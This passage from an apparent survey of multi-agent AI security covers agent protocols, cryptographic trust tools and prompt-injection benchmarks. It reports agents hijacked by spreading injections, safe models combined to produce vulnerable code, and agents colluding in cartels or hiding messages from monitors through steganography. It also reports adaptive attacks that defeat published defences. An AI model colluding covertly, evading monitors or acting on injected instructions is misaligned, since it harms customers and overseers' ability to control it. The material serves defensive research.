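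Forkast reports that the security firm Trend Micro found 492 MCP servers reachable over a network with no authentication or encryption, which gave strangers direct access to 1,402 tools. The count does not show what share of all servers were exposed this way.

The July version also removed sessions, which used to tie a series of requests together. A server that needs to remember something now gives the agent an identifier, such as a basket number, and the agent sends it back with later requests (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the hotel's server accepts basket 8812 from anyone, an attacker who learns the number can change the booking. The security company Akamai says the new version removes some risks, including session hijacking, but makes developers responsible for building critical security boundaries. According to SecurityWeek, mistakes in those boundaries could give one customer access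 to another's data.

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, with a minor update in May. It requires an agent to check that a caller may see or change a task, but each owner decides who may do what. It also lets an agent pause a task to ask for permission. Suppose the hotel's agent requires a non-refundable deposit of 100 euros. It marks its task as awaiting authorisation. The booking agent cannot approve the deposit, so it pauses its own task, and the request moves up the chain until it reaches the customer. Ghumare advises sending any resulting credential directly to the agent that asked, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read it.

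A2A does not define what the customer's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The hotel may not assume that approval of the deposit also covers a room upgrade later in the same task, but someone has to write the rule that separates the two. Two companies could both follow A2A and still disagree about whether the customer approved one deposit or any deposit. A2A also has no standard registry of agents and leaves payment to separate protocols.

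Several drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, address parts of this. One describes how to record the chain of callers inside a single organisation, and another describes how to share authorisation information between organisations. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026) proposes a common system for identity, limited permissions, delegation between agents and the spread of revocations. Anyone can submit a draft, and none of these is a standard yet.

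### What anyone can check afterwards

Suppose the hotel confirms three nights at 140 euros and then charges 180. If the hotel's agent signed the confirmation, the office can show it to a bank or a court, and the hotel cannot plausibly claim that the office invented it. The signature does not show that the room exists. Either side can also hide messages. If each message includes a digest of the one before it, anyone checking the record can detect a message missing from the middle, but not messages missing from the end.

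Even a complete record may not explain a decision. Ko and colleagues point out that organisations keep separate logs, which privacy rules may prevent them from sharing, and that a language model blends everything it reads. The office might be able to prove that the hotel's agent sent a false price, but not that the price made the planner choose that hotel.

A record deters cheating only if cheating costs something. The hotel could place a deposit D with a third party and lose it if it cancels a confirmed room. If cancelling would earn the hotel g and the office can prove the breach with probability q, a hotel that cares only about money keeps its promise when

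qD > g

If another guest offers 80 euros more for the room and q is 0.8, the deposit has to exceed 100 euros. Someone trustworthy must decide whether a breach occurred, because software can detect a cancellation message but not a guest standing outside a locked door. If an attacker hijacks the hotel's agent, the hotel pays the penalty instead of the attacker, and a malicious rival might hijack the agent to make the hotel lose its deposit. But the threat of losing the deposit also gives the hotel a reason to protect its agent.

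Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. For example, three hotels want to know how many free rooms they have in total. A hotel with 12 free rooms picks three random-looking numbers that add up to 12 modulo 1,000, such as 407, 918 and 687. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other hotels, and they do the same with their own figures. Each hotel then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total modulo 1,000, and no single hotel can work out another's figure. However, two hotels that collude can work out the third's figure by subtracting their own from the total.

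Even a correct calculation can reveal an input. Suppose the office would pay up to 150 euros a night and the hotel would accept 130. If the protocol returns the midpoint, 140, the office can calculate 2 × 140 − 150 = 130 and learn the hotel's minimum. Revealing only whether a deal is possible gives the office less information. But if the office may ask again with different figures, it can find any minimum between 1 and 150 euros in at most eight questions. The method also doesn't make anyone enter a true figure.

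A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The office could prove that it holds an order signed by the customer with a limit of at least 420 euros, without revealing that the actual limit is 450. The proof covers only that statement, so it does not show that the customer understood the order.

Privacy can also make results harder to verify. In a medical example from Ko and colleagues, agents of several companies process a patient's encrypted scans and return an encrypted prescription that only the patient can read. The patient could change the dose before showing the prescription to a pharmacy, and the companies couldn't vouch for it because they never saw the original. A cryptographic proof that the prescription came from the agents' process would help, but Ko and colleagues warn that such methods often need orders of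 magnitude more computation and communication.

ARIA suggests using secure hardware when little is at stake, because it requires less computation than stronger cryptographic methods. An isolated part of a chip runs a program and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. ARIA would reserve the cryptographic methods for valuable transactions that involve little computation or can tolerate delay.

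| Tool | What it guarantees | What someone must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The message came from the holder of a particular key | The key belongs to the named owner, and nobody has stolen it |
| Delegated, revocable credential | The issuer permitted these actions until a stated time | The issuer granted the right permissions, and services check limits and revocations |
| Signed record | The holder of the key signed this exact text | The text is true, and the record is complete |
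| Commitment with a penalty | Breaking the promise costs a known sum if someone proves it | The judge is fair, and the party that pays controls the agent |
| Secure multi-party computation | Nobody learns more than the result reveals | Inputs are true, and not too many parties collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The statement is true, and the proof reveals nothing else | The statement captures what matters, and the data behind it is honest |
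| Secure hardware | A particular program ran in isolation | The manufacturer is honest, and nobody has broken into the chip |

### Agents that set up their own protocols

Specialists have to set up many of these tools, so a small hotel could hardly use them today. ARIA wants agents to do this setup. An agent would find out what its user needs to protect, negotiate common terms with the other side, choose or design a protocol that meets those terms, and give its user a report they can verify. ARIA describes four levels of skill, from an assistant that advises a person to a researcher that invents new cryptographic methods.

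One of ARIA's examples is a lender that proves it has erased an applicant's financial history after making a decision. Secure hardware might show that a certain program deleted its copy, but it could not rule out that another copy had left the program earlier, unless the program's design prevented this and someone had checked the design.

An agent that designs a protocol can also make a subtle mistake that neither user would notice. Choosing from a list of approved protocols is safer, and ARIA plans to support both this approach and systems that construct mathematical proofs of security. ARIA will test the results in public contests called the Arena. The thesis is a research plan, so it offers no evidence yet that agents can design or choose protocols reliably.

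### Seven problems between organisations

Ko and colleagues list seven problems that arise when agents of different organisations work together, and propose a remedy for each.

| Problem | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unvetted teams | A temporary team admits a model with a hidden backdoor | Agents score one another's conduct and exchange signed scores |
| Collusion | Two firms' agents hide messages in invoices | Train agents against simulated colluders |
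| Conflicting goals | A hotel's agent withholds the cheapest room | A supervising language model settles disputes, subject to both owners' approval |
| Drift through shared learning | One firm's corrupted rewards teach every agent an unsafe habit | A shared model rewards each agent for its contribution to the whole |
| Lost origins | A false price passes through three firms and nobody can trace it | Each agent puts a hidden marker in its text |
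| Split questions | A contractor asks one agent for a department's top salary and another who earns it | A filter reads the whole conversation across all agents |
| Privacy against integrity | A patient alters an encrypted service's prescription | Proofs that do not reveal the private data |

Identity tools address only part of this list. They can establish who joined a team and who sent a price, but they don't help if the contractor with two questions is authorised to ask both.

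Ko and colleagues did not test their remedies. The supervising model and the shared reward model work only if both owners trust whoever runs them, and that trust is missing. The filter has to read conversations that the companies may not be allowed to share. Ko and colleagues want developers to hold back large-scale deployment until security tools exist for all seven problems. The table gives some support for caution, at least where agents exchange confidential data, but a hotel booking with a fixed price and a small deposit does not require solving all seven.

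### A genuine agent under an attacker's control

The main objection to this approach is that a signature proves where a message came from, but not that its sender is behaving well. If an injection makes the hotel's agent claim that a customer agreed to pay 40 euros more, the agent signs the claim with the hotel's key and the message passes every authentication check. Tying credentials to keys does not prevent this, because the hijacked agent can use its own key.

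*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* makes the same point about agent cards, whose signatures do not show that an agent is safe or reliable. A properly signed card can even carry an injection in its descriptions, which may end up in the other agent's prompt. The office also cannot inspect the hotel's agent for signs of trouble. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* deliberately lets agents cooperate without revealing their plans or tools.

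The objection is right that an agent's identity does not make it trustworthy. But the rules can require the customer's own signature for a higher price, which would defeat the hijacked agent's claim. Requiring a signature works for any claim that a particular person has the authority to settle, but not for claims such as the room being quiet, which a signature cannot prove.

Narrow credentials also limit the loss if an attacker takes over the booking agent. If the office has six bookings in progress, each with a credential for up to 450 euros, the attacker can commit at most 2,700 euros before the office issues more credentials. With one standing credential for 50,000 euros a month, the attacker could commit the full amount. The 2,700-euro limit holds only if something other than the booking agent issues the credentials, for the same reason that the office keeps its payment controls outside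 the agents.

A hijacked agent may instead mislead the person who approves its requests. AGNTCY suggests showing the approver both the original task and the exact action requested, which would make an unrelated payment easier to spot. But the original task is written in ordinary prose, so software further down the chain cannot check an action against it, and security still depends on the approver's judgment.

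### Fixed forms and free language

An MCP request names the tool the agent wants to use, so software can check that name against a list of permissions. An A2A message has no such field, so the hotel's agent has to work out from the text whether the caller wants a quote, a reservation or a cancellation, and a program that enforces permissions between the two companies has nothing definite to check.

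A rigid protocol would replace the text with a form that has fields for the hotel, dates, price and cancellation terms. Software can check each field, so it would reject a sentence addressed to a language model if one appeared in a date field. But a guest who will arrive after midnight with an elderly dog may need to explain more than the form allows. ARIA lists the choice between free and constrained languages as an open research question.

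AGNTCY outlines a compromise in which the caller sends free text and a declaration of the operation it wants. The declaration may only narrow what the caller is already allowed to do, or the caller could grant itself permissions by declaring them. If the booking agent declares a request for a quote but its text asks to cancel another guest's room, the hotel's agent should refuse. A language model would normally have to notice the mismatch, so it would be safer for ordinary software to read the declaration and withhold the cancellation tool while the agent handles that message.

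The travel office could let its agent negotiate in free text but make commitments only through forms. The agents could discuss the dog freely, but reserving a room or taking a payment would require a completed form that the customer has approved. The conversation would still need limits to prevent leaks.

### When the agents cooperate against everyone else

Forms leave less room for hidden messages, but two agents can still communicate through the values they choose. The cents in a price can take 100 values, so each offer can carry about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). Twenty offers could carry a secret message of 28 letters.

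Agents could also use these trust-building tools against customers. Suppose two hotels' agents agree never to charge less than 160 euros. Each hotel could gain by secretly undercutting the other, a temptation that often breaks up cartels. But if each places a deposit that it loses for undercutting, both have reason to keep to the agreement when qD > g. Encryption would hide the agreement, and zero-knowledge proofs could show, without revealing either hotel's prices, that both had kept to it. ARIA acknowledges that agents with cryptographic skills might collude and form cartels against humans.

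Ko and colleagues see no simple prohibition that would work, because banning all private coordination between agents would also ban useful cooperation. Voting may fail too, since the colluding agents may outnumber the honest ones. An owner can allow its own agent to sign only certain documents, such as reservation forms, which makes it harder for the agent to join a cartel without the owner's knowledge. Owners who want the cartel will not impose that restriction, and a regulator would need the legal power to demand the records of both hotels and the keys to read them.

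## Whether securing each agent secures the whole system

When hotels' agents form a cartel, each agent may be doing what its owner wants, and the harm comes from their combined behaviour. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think this problem is general. They call multi-agent security "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Yet many defences work on one part at a time. Self-play training hardens a single model, CaMeL protects a single agent, and many filters judge a single message. If they are right, an office could have all of these defences working and still be insecure.

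### A leak in which every agent obeys its rule

Suppose the travel office wants to keep strangers from learning when a customer's home will be empty. The booking agent may tell a hotel the customer's name and travel dates, but not the home address. The payments agent may send the hotel the name and home address for the invoice, but not the dates. Both agents obey, and a filter that checks each message against its sender's rule passes both. But the hotel receives both messages, so anyone who controls the hotel's agent knows which house will be empty and when.

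Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this pattern into a theorem. It describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form "whoever has all of these can also get that". The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything one can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. Let d be the dates, h the home address and e the knowledge that the home is empty. The single rule {d, h} → e then gives

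cl({d}) = {d}, cl({h}) = {h}, cl({d, h}) = {d, h, e}

Neither agent can give away e alone, but the two together can. Such a combination requires a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, any path to e would start from a single capability, and the agent holding it would be unsafe on its own.

Spera, who has filed a provisional patent on the checking method, concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper also reports that in 42.6% of 900 runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks, at least one step needed several earlier results at once. Rules with several preconditions are therefore common, though the figure does not show how often they lead to harm.

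The theorem rules out certifying agents separately, but they can still be certified together. Given the rules, software can quickly compute the closure of the office agents' combined capabilities, which would include e. The office could then block any recipient from getting both the dates and the address, provided its software records what every agent has sent each hotel. This weakens the case for relying only on narrow permissions for each agent and supports policies that cover the whole system. The hard part is writing the rules, because a hotel might also infer that a home is empty from other details, such as a flight time and a postcode.

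Checking the whole system without such a list is much harder. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider agents that can write and run any program. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. Limits on memory and running time make a version of the question decidable, but a checker that can only observe the agent's responses may have to try every possible context. If a context holds L entries and each can take B + 1 values, the checker needs at least

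(B + 1)^L + L − 1

observations. With ten values and twenty entries, that is more than 10^20. Reading the agent's code or weights does not remove the difficulty in general, because the problem is still PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast method for such problems.

These results cover agents in general, but a designer can build a particular agent that is easier to check. If the payment service accepts only the payee in a confirmed order, nobody has to predict what the payments agent will try. Some limits also add up across agents, so four agents that can each spend at most 450 euros can spend at most 1,800 euros together. Control-flow integrity can fail when each agent runs CaMeL separately, but Multi-CaMeL's protocol preserves it when the agents are combined. Securing each agent can therefore secure the whole system, but only for particular properties and under rules that govern how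 the agents interact.

### Malicious instructions that spread

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested whether hardening every agent in the same way protects the group. They simulated a chemical laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager and an operator for the laboratory's robot. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the other five. The attack succeeded if an agent ran code that made the robot cause an explosion.

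The researchers compared four defences. Two added safety guidance to every agent's standing instructions. The other two, which they call vaccines, gave every agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Each type had a passive version, which encouraged agents to be wary or refuse, and an active version, which also encouraged them to act against the spread of malicious messages, for example by warning other agents. In a separate experiment, Peigné and colleagues gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they accepted. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models, in per cent.

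| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Passive instructions | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Active instructions | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Active vaccine | 90.0 | 87.6 |

All four defences reduced explosions on average and also reduced the number of messages from compromised agents, so hardening individual agents did help the system. One possible explanation comes from a simple model in which each hijacked agent passes the instruction to three others, and each of those obeys with probability p. A hijacked agent then recruits 3p others on average. If p is 0.4, it recruits 1.2, and the instruction can keep spreading through a large network. If p is 0.3, it recruits 0.9, and the instruction dies out after hijacking about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 agents on average. A modest improvement in each agent can therefore stop the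 instruction from continuing to spread, though it may still reach the agent that controls the robot before it dies out.

The paper describes a potential trade-off between security and cooperation, but on average only the safety instructions reduced cooperation. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, active instructions prevented every explosion, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. The vaccines left acceptance almost unchanged but were not reliable on every model. With GPT-4o mini, half of the runs ended in an explosion with the passive vaccine, the same share as without a defence. Instructions could also reduce security. With GPT-3.5, the active ones lowered the share of runs without an explosion from 86.1% to 66.7%.

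Accepting odd requests is only a proxy for cooperation, and the researchers did not measure whether the laboratory still did its research well. They also used twelve fixed attacks, and their models dated from 2023 and 2024. But the agents mostly passed on the malicious instruction in their own words, and this probably applies more widely. A filter that looks for copies of the original would miss most of the spread.

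Errors can also build up without an attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The model could answer about 96% of factual questions from the original articles, but under 60% after eight rewrites. Each rewrite lost only about 6% of what remained, which might look acceptable in a test of a single agent.

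### Safe models, harmful combinations

An attacker can also exploit the differences between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker who divides a harmful task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that refuses less often. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless parts to the capable model and the easy but harmful parts to the weaker one.

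The 43% success rate mentioned earlier came from pairing Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B in a test that asked for programs with a deliberate security flaw. Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama alone succeeded in 2.0% of 300 cases, or 3.3% when the attacker divided the task but gave Llama both parts. No other pair tested showed as large a jump. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, succeeded in 25.3% of cases alone and 31.3% with Opus. GPT-4 judged the results, which adds some uncertainty but is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

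The capable model only did ordinary programming, so training it to refuse harmful requests more often would not have helped. This finding weakens any safety case that rests on testing models one at a time. The other defenses would also help little, because the attacker runs the combined system and would not install limits, voting or monitors in it.

The models in that experiment are now old, but *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect within single systems whose agents all ran on the same model. The researchers gave the systems harmful requests from a malicious user. A single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks in a web browser. The figure rose to 38% when a central agent divided the work between two specialists. The researchers think each specialist saw too little of the task to recognise the harm. Performance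 on legitimate tasks rose slightly, from 92.9% to 95.2%, so the more dangerous design would have scored higher on an ordinary test of usefulness.

Newer and better-trained models mostly resisted. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the harmful coding tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7% of the browser tasks. But Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% with a single agent to 40% with two specialists. A well-trained model can apparently recognise some harmful tasks from fragments, so hardening each agent is more useful than the slogan that security is non-compositional suggests. Hardening cannot help when the fragments are harmless on their own, as they were for Claude 3 Opus.

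### How the connections change the risk

Hagag and colleagues also varied how four specialists communicated. Besides the star, they tested a chain, in which each agent works on the previous one's output, and a mesh, in which the agents communicate as equals. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

| Arrangement | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
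| Star | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The star was the riskiest arrangement for browsing and the least risky of the three for coding. In the browser mesh, every agent could see the user's goal, and the system refused 78% of harmful requests at the planning stage, compared with 45% in the star. In the coding chain, agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in turn. The researchers suggest that a harmful request looked like a normal specification by the time it reached the later agents. The desktop results are less certain because there were only 44 harmful tasks, and the single agent and the chain differed by only five.

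Showing every agent the full history did not reliably help. It lowered the success rate from 20.6% to 15.0% in the coding mesh but raised it from 13.6% to 18.2% in the desktop mesh. Designers therefore have no safe layout to copy, which supports methods such as MaMa that attack and revise a complete design for a particular job. However, Hagag and colleagues did not test injections or compromised agents.

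The connections between agents can also stop an attack from spreading. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) reports that two existing general-purpose attacks succeeded up to 76.7% of the time against single agents but failed to make multi-agent systems take harmful actions such as deleting files. A deceptive pop-up could mislead the browsing agent, but the malicious command did not reach the agents that could act on it. But the paper also shows that an attacker who plans around the connections can route an instruction through several agents to a sensitive one.

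*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies another kind of attack, with one part in the user's prompt and the other in a template at a compromised agent. The attack activates only if both parts come together at that agent, so its chance of success depends partly on how messages are routed. A filter that checks each part separately has the same problem as the office's filter had with the dates and the address.

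Shared memory connects agents even when they do not message each other. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that memory and network structure make an attack much harder to undo than in a single-agent system. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite work in which one malicious image could infect up to a million agents, and the number of steps needed grew only logarithmically with the number of agents. If infections doubled every round, twenty rounds would be enough to reach a million. Run-time detectors can still help by cutting connections, but only if they act early.

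### Messages that no reader can detect

Agents that cooperate against their owners may also hide their communication using steganography, which means concealing a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a polite email about breakfast times. The strongest results on steganography concern passive observers, who can read every message but do not change any.

Let P be the probability distribution of the texts an agent would normally write, and Q the distribution of its texts when they carry hidden messages. A scheme is perfectly secure if Q = P. Any detector D then flags both kinds of text equally often:

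Pr(D flags a text from Q) = Pr(D flags a text from P)

A better detector would not help, because texts with hidden messages are statistically identical to ordinary texts. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary texts will also flag 1% of the texts with hidden messages.

The result holds only if the agents can encode messages in this way without disturbing the distribution, and if the normal text has some variety. A reply that can only be "confirmed" carries no hidden information in its wording. In the basic version, the sender and receiver must also share a secret key in advance. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that later schemes relax this condition. One from 2004 lets agents agree on a key covertly if they can use a public-key infrastructure, a system that links public keys to their owners. One from 2026 doesn't need that infrastructure. The tools that help honest agents identify each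 other can therefore help colluding agents too, but withholding those tools would not reliably prevent collusion.

Language models have shown weaker forms of this ability. In experiments by Motwani and others, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, models with no special training passed hidden messages past equally capable overseers. Larger models did better, and success rose when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Other work found that simple hidden codes can emerge when training rewards them. A good detector might find such codes, because they need not be perfectly secure. Perfectly secure codes are a concern because someone could give agents the necessary software or build the ability into a model. These results do not show that ordinary agents already collude undetectably.

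The theory is still a serious problem for defences that only read messages, including the anomaly detectors in BlindGuard and SAIGuard. It is less of a problem for fault tolerance, because the classical bounds already allow for Byzantine agents that coordinate freely. Secret messages therefore do not break the guarantee while there are at most f such agents. But secret messages could help the attacker recruit more agents and exceed f.

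### Limiting, altering and watching

One reply is to limit the harm that hidden coordination can do. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend constraints on permissions, resources and shared state that hold even if nobody detects the collusion. In the travel office, the most effective limit is on what each agent knows. A nine-digit passport number contains about 30 bits, and the cents in a price can carry about 6.6, so an agent that knows the number could leak it through five price offers. Withholding the number from an agent prevents that agent from leaking it in any form. The steganography results weaken this view the least, although some agent usually has to know the secret to do its job.

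A second response is for the observer to alter messages in transit instead of only reading them. Paraphrasing every message should destroy a code that depends on exact wording. But agents can also hide information in what they choose to say, such as which of two equally good hotels they mention first, and a faithful paraphrase preserves that choice.

Paraphrasing can also reduce agents' performance. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested it on ChatDev, a system whose agents write software together, by having the agents try to write five games ten times each. Without paraphrasing, 15 of the 50 attempts fully succeeded, compared with 4 with a simple paraphraser and 3 with one that took the context into account. Hidden channels remained despite the paraphrasing. Fifty attempts are too few to estimate the loss precisely, but it was large enough to make this defence unattractive for such work.

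Replacing free text with a restricted format may limit agents' usefulness less. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues summarise a travel-planning study by Abdelnabi and others in which one layer of software turned outside requests into a fixed protocol, another withheld unnecessary personal data, and a third checked the agent's proposed actions. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%, attacks that deleted calendar entries fell from 45% to zero, and the agent could still complete complex tasks. The study dealt with manipulation by outside parties, so it does not show how well the layers would stop two agents that share a secret code.

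Defenders can also watch for the effects of collusion. Suppose the travel office suspects that its booking agent is secretly telling a hotel how much each customer will pay. For a series of test customers, the office could set each customer's limit at random to 150 or 200 euros and compare the hotel's offers. If the offers are consistently higher when the limit is 200, and the hotel has no legitimate way to know the limit, the office can conclude that information is leaking without decoding any messages.

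This method needs many comparable transactions and an effect the office can measure. It could expose a hotel that repeatedly overcharges, but by then some customers may have paid too much. It would probably miss the theft of one passport number, because the thief could use the number somewhere the office never sees.

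## Whether defences survive attackers who adapt

Many of the success rates quoted for filters, monitors and training methods come from attacks written in advance and never changed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of test with a harder one. They gave GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated office, travel and chat tasks with injections planted in the data, and added no defence. A standard injection never succeeded, which made the model look safe, but a program that kept rewriting the injection in response to the model's behaviour succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

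### What each kind of test can show

Researchers test defences with fixed sets of attacks, programs that search for better attacks, people paid to break in, and, less often, live arenas where agents and attackers respond to one another.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks | Whether a change helps against known attacks, cheaply and in the same way for every system | How the system fares once attackers have studied it |
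| Automated adaptive search | That a defence fails, and after how many attempts | That a defence holds, since a longer or cleverer search might succeed |
| Paid human attackers | Weaknesses that no search program was looking for | A rate that allows fair comparison, since people differ in skill and choose their own targets |
| Live arena | Failures that arise only when several agents and attackers adapt to one another | Which cause produced a result, since no two sessions are alike |

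None of these methods can put an upper limit on the damage, and fixed sets of attacks also become outdated. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, point out that adaptive attacks now get past defences that once had a 0% attack success rate, while the published sets still contain old attacks on models that few people still use.

### Three benchmarks for agents

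AgentDojo supplied many of the figures in earlier sections. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting (office, chat, travel or banking) gives 629 cases:

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now over 900 pairs. The attacker may write text only where a stranger plausibly could, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker reached the goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

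AgentDojo's first attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when a detector was added. The AgentDojo paper warns that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, and AgentDojo is designed to let others add attacks adapted to each defence. Nasr and colleagues observe that newer defences quickly beat AgentDojo's original fixed attacks.

AgentDojo tests one agent at a time, whereas BAD-ACTS and PEAR test several together. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, built BAD-ACTS from five systems: a travel planner, a personal assistant, a financial newspaper, a software company and a debate. All but the debate match the settings of the later MaMa experiments. Each agent takes a turn as the attacker, which must get another agent to perform one of 238 harmful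 actions, such as deleting a file, while appearing to do its own job. The benchmark checks tool calls against fixed rules.

Nöther and colleagues also tried two weaker attackers, which could only add a blunt instruction to the user's request or to a tool's output. The table gives success rates in per cent for the models tested against all three attackers.

| Model | One hostile agent | Text in the user's request | Text in a tool's output |
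|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 37.6 |
| Command-R | 48.6 | 35.7 | 14.0 |
| Mistral | 58.7 | 57.8 | 37.7 |
| Llama 8B | 67.6 | 52.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8 | 60.0 | 59.4 |
| Llama 70B | 81.7 | 64.1 | 30.9 |

The models' safety ranking depends on whether the attack comes through a hostile agent or corrupted tools. Qwen3 was the safest of the six against a hostile agent but only fourth against corrupted tools, while Llama 70B moved from last place to third. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines the same problem with 13 models on AgentDojo. Nöther and colleagues conclude that other agents manipulate an agent much more effectively than fixed text does. This is plausible, but their counting method exaggerates the difference because the first column records a success if any of the agents succeeded in its turn as attacker.

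*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests an arrangement like the travel office's, in which a planner gives orders and an executor carries them out. It uses 84 tasks adapted from AgentDojo and 120 attack tasks, which try to cause harmful actions, leak private data or waste computation. The attacker may speak as the user, add text to the messages between the two agents, or rewrite an agent's standing instructions. Small programs written for each task check whether the attack worked.

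When both agents ran on small GPT-5 models, injections calling for harmful actions succeeded 82.0% of the time if they reached the planner at the start, 60.6% if they were in the orders to the executor, and 76.1% if they were in the executor's report. Dong and colleagues conclude that attacks on the planner do the most damage, which fits the idea that a bad plan spoils everything after it. But the executor is also vulnerable. When the attacker rewrote the standing instructions of Gemini agents, attacks calling for harmful actions succeeded 85.2% of the time through either the planner or the executor.

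PEAR's results on attacks that waste computation are harder to interpret. Every such attack on the GPT systems succeeded, but PEAR counts an attack as successful if the system runs out of time or retries too often. Dong and colleagues note that larger models reach the time limit more often because they reason for longer, so the test may count a system's ordinary slowness as a successful attack.

All three benchmarks give some sign that more capable models are easier to attack. One reason is that a weak model often fails to carry out the attacker's task even after an injection has fooled it. But the pattern is not firm. Dong and colleagues' example rests on a difference of 1.5 percentage points, with standard errors of 1.2 and 2.7, and a much larger public competition showed little consistent relation between capability and resistance.

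### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve published defences that work in four different ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for instance, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that look for hostile text.
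- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails.

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a chat model. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

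The automated attackers all work in a loop, in which they propose attacks, score the results and use the most promising attempts to write the next proposals. One is a language model that improves through reinforcement learning, in 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. Another uses the target model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. A third, the search attack, has Gemini 2.5 Pro write new injections and a second model rate their effect from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts per scenario. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacker that seemed most likely to work.

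The learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also made the model protected by Data Sentinel do a different task from the one requested, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search attack raised this to 96%.

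The next table shows the defences that the researchers combined with several models on AgentDojo. They used 80 scenarios and compared the search attack with a standard injection from the benchmark. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: standard injection | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: standard injection | GPT-5 Mini: search | Tasks completed by Gemini, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
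| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74.2 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75.3 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73.2 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39.2 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39.2 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72.2 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 58.8 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 57.7 |

Testing with the standard injection made PIGuard and MELON look perfect on Gemini, but showed no difference between defended and undefended models on GPT-5 Mini.

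PIGuard held up best on Gemini. In Liu's tests, which allowed few false alarms, it missed nearly all of AgentDojo's injections. Here it stopped every standard injection, but Gemini completed about half as many tasks, presumably because the filter also blocked a lot of harmless data. PromptGuard stopped very few attacks, though it barely reduced the number of completed tasks.

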